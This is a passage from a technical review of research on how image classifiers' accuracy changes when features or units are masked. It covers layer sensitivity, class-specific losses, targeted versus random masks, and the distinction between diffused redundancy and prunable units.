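These curves show training accuracy in networks that had to memorize, not how much test accuracy an ordinary classifier keeps at a given masked fraction. Morcos and colleagues published them as plots without a table of values, so the curves are better for comparing networks than for reading off percentages.

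### Does a flatter curve mean a better network?

Shuffled labels are an artificial case, so Morcos and colleagues also trained 200 networks on the ordinary CIFAR-10 data. The networks had the same architecture and differed only in their random starting weights, the order of the training images, and the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. The five networks that generalized best to new images lost less accuracy when their features were masked than the five that generalized worst.

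Across all 200 networks, a larger area under the curve went with lower generalization error, but the relation was not smooth because the networks fell into separate clusters. These seemed to correspond to robust and fragile kinds of solution. Morcos and colleagues caution that the training procedure may have produced the gap between clusters, but they found the same negative relation within clusters.

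Another experiment used 192 CIFAR-10 networks, two for each of 96 combinations of training settings such as learning rate and batch size. The rank correlation between area under the curve and test accuracy was 0.914, where 1 would mean that both measures put the networks in the same order. To test whether this correlation was useful in practice, the researchers repeatedly drew 48 of the 96 combinations at random and picked the combination with the largest area.

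| The chosen setting was among the | Chosen by area under the curve | Chosen blindly |
|---|---|---|
| best 1 of 48 | 13% | 2% |
| best 5 of 48 | 83% | 10% |
| best 10 of 48 | 98% | 21% |

The last column is calculated as 1/48, 5/48 and 10/48. The chosen setting was on average one percentage point less accurate than the best one, so choosing by area reliably finds a good network but rarely the best. The curve also indicated overfitting. As a digit network trained, the area began to shrink at about the point where the loss on test images stopped following the loss on training images.

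These results do not show that robustness to masking causes good generalization. Learning rate and batch size varied across the 192 networks and could have influenced both. The comparison also covers only one architecture and one small data set, so the rank correlation of 0.914 is no reason to expect a more accurate architecture to have a flatter curve than a less accurate one.

### Early layers and late layers

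The clearest layer-by-layer curves come from Cheney, Schrimpf and Kreiman (2017), in *On the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks*. They damaged one layer at a time in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. The intact network had a top-5 accuracy of 79.1%. In one experiment, they set randomly chosen weights to zero. Zeroing half the weights in the first convolutional layer reduced top-5 accuracy to 26.9%. Accuracy was 60.7% when they did the same to the second layer, and at least 70.8% for the third, fourth or fifth. Zeroing 30% of the first layer's weights reduced accuracy more than zeroing 70% in any of the last three convolutional layers.

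Those figures are for damaged weights, and each filter in the damaged layer still produced a distorted feature map. In a second experiment, closer to feature masking, Cheney and colleagues removed whole filters by setting all their incoming weights and their biases to zero. Because AlexNet has no batch normalization, a removed filter's feature map is zero for every image, as it would be under a fixed channel mask.

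Masking whole feature maps reduced accuracy more than removing the same share of scattered weights in every convolutional layer and at every fraction from 10% to 90%, except at 90% in the second layer, where the two were indistinguishable. With 30% of the first layer's feature maps masked, the network lost more than 70% of its accuracy, leaving top-5 accuracy below 24%. With half masked, it lost more than 95%, leaving top-5 accuracy below 4%.

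In the second to fifth layers, accuracy fell almost in a straight line as the masked fraction grew, and a linear fit explained 96% of the variation. A line from 79.1% for the intact network to the chance level of 0.5% passes through these values:

| Masked fraction of one layer's feature maps | Top-5 accuracy on the straight line |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 59% |
| 0.5 | 40% |
| 0.75 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 8% |

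These values are interpolated, not measured, and any one layer may lie several points above or below them. They still give a rough idea of how an old network responds to random channel masks without retraining. On this line $p_{90}$ is only about 10%, so AlexNet's convolutional layers had little redundancy.

Removing scattered weights does much less harm than removing whole feature maps, partly because random weight removal makes a separate draw for every filter. Each filter loses different inputs, so the errors can average out in the next layer. Removing a feature map takes the same input away from every filter that uses it. Cheney and colleagues also suggest that a filter missing half its weights may still detect most of what it detected before, whereas the information in a removed filter may exist nowhere else.

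The fragility of the first layer is harder to explain. Damage there has more chances to grow because it passes through every later layer. That alone should make the harm decline steadily with depth, but Cheney and colleagues found that it levelled off from the third layer on. They also noticed that removing the first few filters from an intact first layer did most of the harm, while removing another from an already depleted layer changed little. They concluded that first-layer filters depend on one another, so each is of limited use without the rest.

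Morcos and colleagues masked one unit at a time, measured the loss on test images, and also found that early layers matter more in all three of their networks. In a convolutional network, this comparison partly reflects layer width. Their CIFAR-10 network has 64 feature maps in its first layer and 512 in its last, so masking one map removes 1.6% of the first layer but only 0.2% of the last. Width can't explain the result for the digit network, because its hidden layers each had 128 units in this experiment.

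If early layers are the fragile ones, the cumulative curves from the same work make the network look more robust to masking than it is. The last three layers of the CIFAR-10 network hold 1,536 of its 2,816 feature maps, so at a masked fraction of 0.5 on that curve, the first eight layers are still untouched. Random masks spread over the whole network would probably reduce accuracy more.

The pattern does not hold everywhere. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) removed filters from each convolutional layer of a batch-normalized VGG-19 trained on ImageNet. When they removed 10% of a layer's filters, accuracy dropped most for the layers they number 33 and 46. The numbering evidently also counts normalization, activation and pooling steps, which would make these the 11th and 15th of the 16 convolutional layers. At 25%, these two stood out less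 because several earlier layers (7, 17 and 20) had become much more sensitive. Removing filters from layer 40, the 13th convolutional layer, hardly reduced accuracy at either level, although it lies between layers 33 and 46.

The experiment is hard to compare with AlexNet, partly because its masks were not random. Meyes and colleagues removed each filter in turn, together with the filters whose weights were most similar to its own. Similar filters tend to produce similar feature maps, so these masks remove near-copies together, which by the margin arithmetic is the worst way to lose them. A layer with many near-duplicates could look fragile under these masks even if it is robust to random ones.

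Batch normalization can also turn a deleted filter's zeros into a constant, and some of the measured accuracy loss may come from those constants.

The evidence that the first layer is fragile is therefore good for AlexNet and suggestive for a few other networks. It doesn't show that sensitivity generally declines from layer to layer.

### Losses that the overall curve hides

An accuracy curve averages over all classes, and a mask can greatly reduce accuracy on some of them without moving the average much. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, measured this in an AlexNet trained to recognize 365 kinds of place. One feature map in its fifth and last convolutional layer responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms.

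Every class has the same number of test images, so a loss of 23 points in one of 365 classes lowers the average accuracy by 0.06 points. A mask that reduced accuracy on 35 classes from 50.6% to zero and left the rest unchanged would lower overall accuracy by less than five points, and the network would still pass by the $p_{90}$ measure.

For more than half of the feature maps in this layer, masking that map alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by 10 points or more. The largest drop for a class was 50 points, but masking a single map never lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point. Accuracy on some classes rose slightly when a map was masked, which offset part of the losses in the average.

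For each unit, Zhou and colleagues report the largest accuracy drop among 365 classes, with each drop measured on 200 images. The largest of many noisy measurements is an overestimate on average. To control for this, they masked random directions instead of units. They rotated the layer's activations onto a new set of axes, set one coordinate to zero and rotated back. This removes as many dimensions as masking a unit does, but no particular feature map. The worst-hit class lost less accuracy under these masks, so the units are specialized.

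In a very narrow network, removing a single unit can noticeably lower overall accuracy. Meyes and colleagues trained a digit classifier with just 20 units in its first hidden layer and 10 in its second, which reached 94.6% accuracy. Removing a single first-layer unit lowered accuracy by anywhere from almost nothing to 44.5 points. Without the most important unit, accuracy fell by more than 80 points on each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9. Removing another unit lowered overall accuracy by 11.6 points, nearly all of it from errors on the digit 1. For four of the 20 units, removal made little difference.

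Removing one unit lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7 points. Meyes and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off made in training, where the network misclassifies a few images of one class but classifies many more images of the others correctly.

### Random and targeted masks

The difference between random and targeted masks is greatest when the target is a single class. Zhou and colleagues chose a class and removed units one at a time, each time picking the unit whose loss most reduced accuracy on that class. They did this for every class in the place-recognition network and averaged the results.

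| Units removed from the last convolutional layer | Share of the layer | Loss for the targeted class | Loss with random units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2% | about 28 points | negligible |
| 10 | 4% | more than 40 points | negligible |

Accuracy on some classes was close to zero after 10 to 15 removals. The layer has 256 feature maps, so a random mask of this size would usually miss most of the ones that matter for any given class. If the same validation images were used to pick the units and measure the loss, the measured losses for targeted masks are somewhat too high, but hardly by enough to account for a gap this wide. The flat result for random units covers only small masks, so it doesn't show what happens when 50% of the units are masked at random.

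The order in which feature maps are removed can determine whether accuracy falls or rises. Zhao and Zhang (2021), in *Quantitative Performance Assessment of CNN Units via Topological Entropy Calculation*, ranked the 512 feature maps in the last convolutional layer of VGG16 by how consistently each one showed the same spatial pattern across pictures of one class, partridges. When they removed the most consistent maps first, accuracy on partridges fell to zero after about 38 maps (7% of the layer). When they started with the least consistent, accuracy rose from 54% to 100% with 96% of the layer removed, and collapsed only when they removed the last few maps.

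Every test image in the experiment that scored 100% with 4% of the features was a partridge, so a network that labeled every image "partridge" would get the same score. Zhao and Zhang therefore also computed balanced accuracy, which averages the share of partridges that the network recognizes and the share of other images that it correctly rejects. Repeating the procedure for all 1,000 ImageNet classes raised balanced accuracy from 0.759 to 0.945 on average. This shows that a small set of features can detect one class well, but each class needed its own mask, and no single mask improved the 1,000-way classifier by nearly as much.

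The experiment also shows that masking part of a layer can raise the loss (a penalty for giving the true class a low probability) more than masking all of it. When the most consistent feature maps were removed first, the loss peaked at 12.32, compared with 8.71 when the whole layer was set to zero. The remaining features were evidence for other classes, so the network became confidently wrong, whereas a fully masked layer provides no evidence from the image for any class.

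Targeting also matters when channels are chosen for masking by what they do across all classes. *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (2025) compares masking channels that respond to an object in the same way whatever its size with masking equally many random channels. To make the comparison on resized images fair, the experimenters wanted random sets that did at least as much damage on normal-sized images. Such sets were rare in one of the two blocks they tested, so the size-independent channels there were evidently more important than average even for normal-sized images.

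The gap between targeted and random damage is similarly wide for single weights. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* uses "neuron" to mean one weight, so its results concern connections, not features. Disturbing the largest 10% of weights reduced accuracy by 45% to 80% under some kinds of disturbance, while disturbing random weights reduced it by 3% to 7%. Size therefore helps identify an important group of weights, but it doesn't reliably show whether a particular weight matters. About a third of those large weights had minimal effect, and the overlap between the largest weights and the ones whose removal hurt accuracy most was at most about 25%, compared with 10% for two unrelated rankings.

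### Why class selectivity is a poor guide

It seems natural to assume that the units most specific to one class are the ones a classifier needs most. Morcos and colleagues tested this with a selectivity index borrowed from neuroscience:

$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average activation over all other classes. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one.

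"On the importance of single directions for generalization" masked units one by one and compared each unit's selectivity with the resulting increase in test loss. The rank correlation was 0.095 in the digit network, close to zero, and −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 networks, where more selective feature maps were, if anything, less important. Nearly all of that negative correlation came from the early layers. In later layers, selectivity and importance were unrelated. In the ImageNet network, highly selective feature maps were no more important than the others.

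The index can mislead. CIFAR-10 has six animal classes and four vehicle classes. Suppose one unit has an average activation of 1 for frogs and 0.1 for every other class. Its selectivity is $0.9/1.1 = 0.82$. A second unit has an average activation of 1 for all six animals and 0 for all four vehicles. If any one animal is taken as its top class, its average over the other nine classes is $5/9$, so its selectivity is only 0.29. Yet the second unit separates animals from vehicles in every image, while the first helps mainly with frogs, a tenth of the test set.

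Morcos and colleagues went further and suggested that highly selective units might harm a network, and that studying them to understand the network might be misleading. Zhou and colleagues disputed the second point. They confirmed that masking more selective units reduces overall accuracy less, but found that the relation reversed for the worst-hit class. The more selective the masked unit, the more accuracy tended to drop on the class it responded to most strongly.

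A unit's selectivity can help predict which class will lose the most accuracy when the unit is masked, but it predicts the total loss poorly. A simple classifier trained on the selectivity of units in three networks correctly identified the most affected of the 365 classes for 38% of the units in two other networks, compared with 0.3% for guessing.

Other measures predict overall damage better. In the place-recognition network, the summed absolute size of a unit's weights correlated with both overall and single-class damage. In the small digit networks of Meyes and colleagues, the most important units were generally those whose incoming weights had changed most from their random starting values. Both measures take little compute because neither requires running a test set. However, these relationships hold only on average across many units, and neither measure accounts for two units that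 could compensate for each other. In the digit network, removing one pair of units together made the network misread more than half the images of one digit that it had still read correctly with either unit missing alone.

### Newer networks

For more recent architectures, many of the available numbers measure something slightly different from the accuracy of an unaltered network. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, cited earlier for its ConvNeXt-Base result, has the most detailed numbers. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-100 after channels are randomly removed from the last layer, averaged over 50 draws, again with a new linear probe for each draw.

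| Channels removed | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | ConvNeXt-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1% | 79.2% | 82.6% | 88.2% |
| 50% | 77.8% | 79.2% | 82.4% | 88.2% |
| 80% | 77.0% | 79.1% | 81.8% | 88.0% |
| 90% | 75.1% | 78.6% | 80.0% | 87.5% |
| 95% | 67.3% | 77.2% | 74.2% | 86.3% |
| 98% | 49.5% | 75.1% | 59.6% | 80.7% |

Because of the new probes, these figures are best read as optimistic estimates of what the original classifier would score under the same masks. The effect of removing a given percentage of channels also depends on the layer's width. ResNet-18 ends in 512 channels, DenseNet-121 and ConvNeXt-Base in 1,024, and ResNet-50 in 2,048, so removing 98% leaves 11 channels in ResNet-18 and 41 in ResNet-50. ResNet-18 with 90% removed and DenseNet-121 with 95% removed both have 52 channels left, and their accuracies are similar (75.1% and 74.2%). ConvNeXt-Base reaches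 86.3% with 52 channels, so width doesn't fully explain the differences.

The loss also depends on the task. On Stanford Dogs, where the classes are breeds, ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 78.6% to 65.3% with 90% of its channels removed, a loss of 13 points compared with three on CIFAR-100. ConvNeXt-Base lost less than one point on Stanford Dogs. ResNet-18 presumably needs more of its features to distinguish similar breeds than to distinguish CIFAR-100 classes such as bicycles and whales.

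One experiment in the same work set growing shares of the last stage's channels to zero without otherwise changing the classifier. It measured the average probability that the classifier gave to the right answer on test pictures of Birman cats. The targeted masks first removed the channels most closely tied to the cat's tail, as ranked from a single picture.

| Channels masked | Random order | Tail channels first | Tail channels last |
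|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| 70% | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.88 |

The average probability of the right class sets a minimum for accuracy, because an image can only get the wrong label if that probability is 0.5 or less. Under random masks of 70%, the average was 0.83, so at most 34% of images could be that low and accuracy was at least 66%. The same calculation gives at least 80% for random masks of 40%, but only 22% for the tail-first mask of 70%. True accuracy was probably well above these minimums. The result covers one class and one layer close to the output, where the earlier work also found that networks tolerate masking best.

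*Do ResNets Route?* (2026) tests far more masks, but each one removes the contributions of whole blocks instead of single features. ResNet-18 has eight residual blocks, so there are $2^8 = 256$ ways to switch their added terms on or off while leaving the shortcuts in place. The paper tests all of them on 10,000 images, and tests all 65,536 combinations for the 16-block ResNet-34 on 1,000 images. The images have no labels, so the paper measures how often the masked network agrees with the intact one, which can differ a lot from accuracy. If the intact network is right on 70% of images and the masked one agrees with it on 80%, the masked network's accuracy could be anything from 50%, if every changed answer was right before, to 90%, if every changed answer is now right.

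## Redundancy: how much the remaining features can replace

A classifier keeps its accuracy under masking if the remaining features carry the information that the masked ones held and the later layers can use it there. Researchers often check only whether the information is still present, by training a new linear probe on the remaining features. As more features are masked, the probe's accuracy can fall far more slowly than that of the unchanged network under the same mask.

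### Diffused redundancy

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, asked how many randomly chosen units of a layer are enough for a task. They took networks already trained on ImageNet, kept the weights fixed, and used the activations of the penultimate layer, just before the class scores. The tasks were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two other sets of photographs: Flowers, with 102 classes, and Pets, with 37. For one network and one task, the procedure is:

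1. Train a linear probe on all $n$ units of the layer and record its test accuracy, $A(n)$.
2. Choose a number of units to keep, $f$, and draw five random subsets of that size.
3. Train a separate probe on each subset and average the five test accuracies to get $\bar A(f)$.
4. Repeat with other values of $f$ and find the smallest one, $f^*$, at which $\bar A(f)$ is at least $\delta A(n)$, where $\delta$ is a chosen share such as 0.9.

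The diffused redundancy is the share of units that the task can do without:

$$\mathrm{DR}=1-\frac{f^*}{n}$$

The formal definition averages over every subset of size $f$, but a layer of 2,048 units has too many subsets to test, so the experiment used a sample of five. Accuracy varied very little between the five. If a few units held the information, some of the subsets would have missed them and had much lower accuracy, so the redundancy must be spread ("diffused") through the layer.

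The table gives the share of units that each network can lose at $\delta = 0.9$. The last two rows are for vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches instead of relying on stacks of convolutions.

| Network | Units in the layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Flowers | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 90% | 50% | 20% | 90% |
| WideResNet50-2 | 2,048 | 95% | 80% | 50% | 95% |
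| ResNet18 | 512 | 80% | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 95% | 80% | 80% | 95% |
| ViT S-16 | 384 | 70% | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| ViT S-32 | 384 | 70% | 50% | 50% | 70% |

ResNet50 needs about 205 of its 2,048 units for CIFAR-10 and about 1,640 for Flowers. The percentage of units that can be removed depends heavily on the width of the layer. On CIFAR-10 it ranges from 70% to 95%, but the number of units a network has to keep only ranges from about 100 to about 205.

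These figures are coarse because Nanda and colleagues tested only a few subset sizes. They also describe particular trained networks, not whole architectures. The ResNet-50 in the *Adjoint Inversion* experiments lost less than one point on CIFAR-100 with 90% of its channels removed, but the ResNet-50 in this table needed half its units to pass the much looser 90% standard. Both experiments used new probes, so the difference has to come from how the experimenters trained the networks or fitted the probes.

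### A new probe and the old classifier

*Redundancy as a Structural Information Principle for Learning and Generalization* (2025) summarizes these results as showing that randomly subsampling units "hardly degrades downstream accuracy". This is true of a probe trained on the sampled units, but may be badly wrong for a classifier trained on the whole layer.

Suppose a network has two final units, A and B, that are exact copies. Both output 2 for every cat and 0 for every dog, and the network labels an image "cat" when A + B is greater than 3. Masking B sets its output to 0, so the sum for a cat is only 2 and the network labels every image "dog". Its accuracy on an even mix of cats and dogs drops from 100% to 50%. A new probe trained on A alone can still label every image correctly by setting its threshold at 1, because A carries the same information as B.

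Doubling the surviving activation would also fix this example, since only the size of the sum is wrong. Rescaling isn't always enough, because the surviving features may need different weights relative to one another.

*Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) measures the gap on ImageNet, using a frozen vision transformer that had learned its features by filling in hidden parts of images. The researchers trained an ordinary linear probe on all the features, then tested it with only the first half, quarter or eighth of them. They also trained a probe on the combined losses at all four sizes, so that one set of weights had to work with every subset.

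| Features removed | Probe trained only on all the features | Probe trained for all four sizes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.4% | 65.0% |
| 50% | 34.5% | 61.4% |
| 75% | 10.8% | 55.7% |
| 87.5% | 1.4% | 47.4% |

Both probes use the same frozen features, so the difference between them comes entirely from the readout. With half the features gone, the ordinary probe keeps about half its accuracy and the other keeps 94% of its. The right-hand column shows the version that did best on small subsets; other versions lost less accuracy on the full set. These results come from one transformer and one fixed subset per size, so the exact numbers don't carry over to convolutional networks.

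In *Matryoshka Representation Learning*, Kusupati, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) report the most complete curve of accuracy after retraining the classifier, for a convolutional network on its own training task. They trained a ResNet50 on ImageNet and fitted new linear classifiers to random subsets of its 2,048 final features. They also tried a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a test image the label of the closest of 1.3 million stored training images. It has no weights to retrain, but it adapts to missing features because the stored images lose the same ones. The last column is for separate networks that had only the given number of final features from the start.

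| Features kept | Share removed | New linear classifier | Nearest neighbour | Network trained at that width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0% | 76.9% | 71.2% | 76.9% |
| 1,024 | 50% | 76.1% | 70.4% | 76.6% |
| 512 | 75% | 74.9% | 68.8% | 76.2% |
| 256 | 87.5% | 72.4% | 65.8% | 75.7% |
| 128 | 93.8% | 65.7% | 60.9% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 98.4% | 27.2% | 32.9% | 74.6% |
| 8 | 99.6% | 4.6% | 2.4% | 65.3% |

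The new linear classifier needs between 128 and 256 features to reach 69.2% accuracy, which is 90% of the original. With fewer features, accuracy drops steeply. A network trained to classify from eight features can reach 65.3%, but eight random features from the wide network support only 4.6%. So the wide network spreads information over the layer rather than repeating all of it in every small group of units, and the classifier needs a fair number of units to collect most of it.

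### Why almost any subset works

Nanda and colleagues explain the effect through principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a layer's activations vary most from image to image. Each component is a weighted sum of all the units, and the first $k$ components capture as much of the variation as any $k$ weighted sums can. They trained probes on the first $k$ components of ResNet50 and compared them with probes on $k$ random units. The random units did worse when $k$ was below about 20% of the layer, but the two performed similarly above that. The random units also did much better than the last $k$ components, which capture the least variation.

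Suppose, as a simplified model, that the activations of a layer's 2,048 units are all weighted sums of the same 50 quantities. Any 50 units then give 50 equations in 50 unknowns. Unless some of the equations follow from others, a linear probe on those units can in effect solve them and compute anything that a probe on the whole layer could. A mask could therefore remove about 98% of the units, whichever ones it hit, without limiting what a linear probe can compute. Real layers also vary slightly in many other directions, and solving the equations magnifies those small variations, so a real probe needs more units than the minimum.

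The model also shows why an unchanged classifier does worse. The classifier's weights are right for a sum over all 2,048 units, but summing only 50 units with the same weights usually gives a different mixture of the underlying quantities.

The ImageNet results are consistent with the comparison. In the nearest-neighbour test of Kusupati and colleagues, replacing 32 ordinary features with the 32 main directions of variation raised accuracy from 32.9% to 60.8%. With 512, accuracy rose only from 68.8% to 71.1%. Outside vision, *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) similarly reports that text classification can work with less than 0.5% of the dimensions, and that the embeddings used for it vary in comparatively few directions.

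Nanda and colleagues also compared subsets with each other using centred kernel alignment, a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two sets of features arrange the same images. In an adversarially trained ResNet50, two random subsets, each a tenth of the layer, scored about 0.8. In the ordinary ResNet50, each subset had to be a fifth of the layer to reach that score. A high score doesn't guarantee accuracy, though. The similarity curves looked much the same on all four data sets, but the accuracy of the probes differed a lot.

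If only the number of directions mattered, $k$ random weighted sums of all the units should be as good as $k$ random units, but Nanda and colleagues found that they were clearly worse. They conclude that the learned units are a favourable choice of directions. Another possible explanation is that the probes, which all had the same training schedule, learned less well from the random sums.

### What makes a layer more redundant

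Adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to fool it, increased diffused redundancy on all four data sets. The effect was generally stronger when the experimenters limited the total size of each alteration than when they limited the change to each pixel. More training data also increased redundancy. Vision transformers trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of the usual ImageNet, could lose more units than the same transformers trained on the smaller set, though how many more depended on the task.

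The number of units needed depends heavily on the task. Nanda and colleagues suggest that Flowers and CIFAR-100 need more units than Pets and CIFAR-10 because they have more classes. The number of classes can't be the only factor, since the ResNet50 of Kusupati and colleagues needed at most an eighth of its units to keep 90% of its accuracy on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. A network's features presumably suit the classes it was trained on, so a small random subset preserves more of its accuracy on those classes, but this evidence is only suggestive because the two networks were trained separately.

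Redundancy also depends on the width of the final layer. Diffused redundancy shrank in versions of ResNet50 with narrower final layers, and with only eight final units, a probe needed all eight. Several kinds of training that might be expected to rearrange the information made little difference. Matryoshka training forces the first 8, 16, 32 and so on of the features to work by themselves, but random subsets of the features in such a network still did well. Dropout and a penalty on correlated units had almost no effect on measured redundancy.

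The loss is uneven across classes. Nanda and colleagues computed the Gini coefficient of the per-class accuracies, a measure of inequality that is zero when all classes do equally well. It rose as they removed units, in every network and on every data set, because most of the loss was concentrated in a few classes. Zhou and colleagues had found similarly uneven losses in an unchanged classifier. Nanda and colleagues trained every probe anew, so outdated weights cannot explain all of the unevenness. The information for some classes must be less widely spread across units. Where the loss was moderately large, accuracy tended to be slightly more unequal in the Matryoshka network than in the others, so training a network to work with fewer features did not remove the unevenness.

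### Units that can be removed and units that are linearly redundant

In *Frivolous Units*, Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019) distinguished two kinds of unit that are often both called "redundant". They trained networks at widths from a quarter to four times the usual number of units, and counted the units of each kind.

A *prunable* unit is one that the network can lose without significantly changing its output. To estimate how many there are, the experimenters masked random units in the unchanged network and found the largest share they could mask before more than 20% of the test labels changed. In convolutional layers, they counted each position in each feature map as a separate unit, so the masks were element masks. They repeated this three times and kept the best result, which makes the estimate slightly high.

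A unit, here a whole feature map, is *redundant* if its activation is a linear combination of the activations of other units in its layer. The experimenters counted the principal components needed to explain at least 95% of the layer's variance, and treated any units beyond that number as redundant. For example, if 60 components are enough for a layer of 256 feature maps, then 196 of the maps are redundant.

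Each can occur without the other, as Casper and colleagues proved by construction. Take a layer with activations $u$ and outgoing weights $\theta$, and double its width in a way that leaves the intact output exactly the same:

| New units | Weights on the old and new units | More redundant? | More prunable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of $u$ | $\theta$ and $0$ | Yes | Yes |
| Activations unrelated to $u$ | $\theta$ and $0$ | No | Yes |
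| Copies of $u$ | $(\theta+b)/2$ and $(\theta-b)/2$, with $b$ large | Yes | No |

In the last row, $\theta = 1$ and $b = 9$, so the two copies have weights of 5 and −4. For an activation of 2, the intact output is $10 - 8 = 2$. Without the second copy it is 10, and without the first it is −8. A new probe could reproduce the intact output by giving the remaining copy a weight of 1, so the pair is fully redundant by the retrained measure, even though it is fragile by the measure that matters for an unchanged classifier.

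A similar trade-off occurs in trained networks. Casper and colleagues trained AlexNets on CIFAR-10 that differed only in width and in the variance of their random starting weights. With one choice of variance, wider networks were much more resistant to random masks, but their units were only slightly more correlated. With another, correlation increased far more with width, and resistance increased much less. Wider networks maintained their test accuracy in both cases. This is some of the best evidence that linear redundancy poorly predicts the accuracy curve, because the architecture and the data were the same.

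The gain $g$ describes the effect of width. It is the factor by which the number of prunable or redundant units grows when the network's width doubles. If a network of 1,000 units has 200 prunable ones and $g = 3$, the version with 2,000 units has 600, so the share rises from 20% to 30%. The number of units that are not prunable also rises, from 800 to 1,400. With random, untrained weights, the expected gain is 2, so the share doesn't change. In trained networks, the gain was above 2 for both kinds of unit in every setting tested except two, which were redundant units in Inception-v3, an ImageNet network, and prunable units in a ResNet56 trained on random labels.

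Other networks trained on random labels also became more redundant or prunable as they grew wider, so a growing surplus of units does not show that a network has learned anything general. Data augmentation, weight decay and dropout changed the trends only modestly.

### Wide layers that split into near-copies

In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) tested masked networks without the retraining used in the probe experiments. They kept a random subset of the units in a network's last hidden layer, set the others to zero, and left every weight unchanged. They drew 500 random subsets of each size.

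Subsets above a critical size classified nearly all the training images correctly. The table gives approximate critical sizes for a fully connected network that classifies digits as odd or even and for two versions of Wide-ResNet-28, a convolutional network.

| Task | Units in the last hidden layer | Critical size | Share that the mask can remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even digits | 512 | 50 | 90% |
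| CIFAR-10 | 512 | 100 | 80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,024 | 200 | 80% |

These shares are for training images. On test images, a subset above the critical size had roughly the same error as a complete network with that many final units, so the accuracy of smaller networks can be used to estimate the effect of masking. On CIFAR-10, the complete 512-unit network scored 96.1%, and a complete network with 128 final units scored 95.2%. Masking 75% of the larger network's last layer should therefore lower accuracy by about one percentage point. The same comparison for CIFAR-100 gives a drop from 81.9% to about 79.6%. These estimates are rough, but they suggest far more tolerance to masking than in AlexNet's convolutional layers, where masking 10% of the feature maps was enough to lose a tenth of the accuracy.

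Doimo and colleagues took the test error of an ensemble of 20 of the widest networks as the lowest this design can reach. They also found that the excess error above this level fell in proportion to $1/\sqrt{w}$, where $w$ is the number of units kept. Keeping a quarter of the units therefore doubles the excess error. The error of an average of independent measurements falls at the same rate, so they interpreted a large subset of units as a set of independent, noisy measurements of the same features.

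Two further tests support this reading. A linear formula could reconstruct the whole layer's activations almost perfectly from a subset above the critical size. The small remaining errors were nearly uncorrelated between units, as independent noise would be. Subsets below the critical size gave large, correlated errors because they were missing real features of the images.

The near-copies, which they call clones, are groups of units. With a critical size of 100, a layer of 512 units contains about five clones, and each as a whole carries the information in the layer. A single unit doesn't need a twin. (*Redundancy as a Structural Information Principle for Learning and Generalization* describes them as groups of nearly identical neurons, which suggests a much simpler arrangement.)

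Clones appeared only after the network had reached zero training error and trained for a while longer. In the CIFAR-10 network, the full layer reached zero error around epoch 160, while subsets of 128 and 256 units took about 20 more epochs. Training also had to include weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Without it, the reconstruction errors stayed correlated and the $1/\sqrt{w}$ law failed.

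The copies with weights of 5 and −4 may explain why weight decay is needed. The penalty on squared weights is $25 + 16 = 41$ for that pair, but only 0.5 for weights of 0.5 and 0.5, which give the same output. Weight decay thus pushes a network to spread weight evenly among copies, which protects an unchanged classifier. Doimo and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The last layer becomes redundant only if the network as a whole has extra capacity; widening that layer alone is not enough. In a narrow ResNet on CIFAR-10, adding units to the last layer without widening the rest left the test error about the same. A DenseNet with wide intermediate layers and only 128 channels in its last layer became so redundant that 16 random channels, an eighth of the layer, were enough to classify more than 99.5% of the training images correctly.

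Doimo and colleagues found no clones on ImageNet. They trained ResNet50s of several widths, with up to 8,192 final units, four times the standard number. Even the widest network misclassified about 8% of the training images, the reconstruction errors stayed correlated, and a subset of 4,096 units could not reproduce all the relevant variation in the layer.

That result is compatible with the curve from Kusupati and colleagues, in which half of a standard ResNet50's features supported almost full accuracy on ImageNet. A clone has to preserve nearly everything in the layer and keep working with the old weights, whereas a new classifier only needs enough information to choose the right label. A layer can therefore be wide enough to support an accurate new classifier while still being much too narrow to pass the clone test. For the same reason, the mild losses on CIFAR-10 can't be used to predict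 how much accuracy an unchanged ImageNet classifier would lose at the same masked fraction.

### Does more redundancy mean a flatter curve?

Papers often link redundancy to robustness. When features are masked, this link depends on the kind of redundancy, the mask, and whether anyone retrains the readout.

The most useful form of redundancy is exact copies that each supply part of a feature's contribution to the output. By the margin formula, they help an unchanged classifier at every masked fraction, provided that the mask removes each copy independently. With a new probe, a feature is lost only when all its copies are masked. For four copies, the probability is $0.5^4$, or about 6%, at a masked fraction of 0.5, and $0.9^4$, or about 66%, at 0.9.

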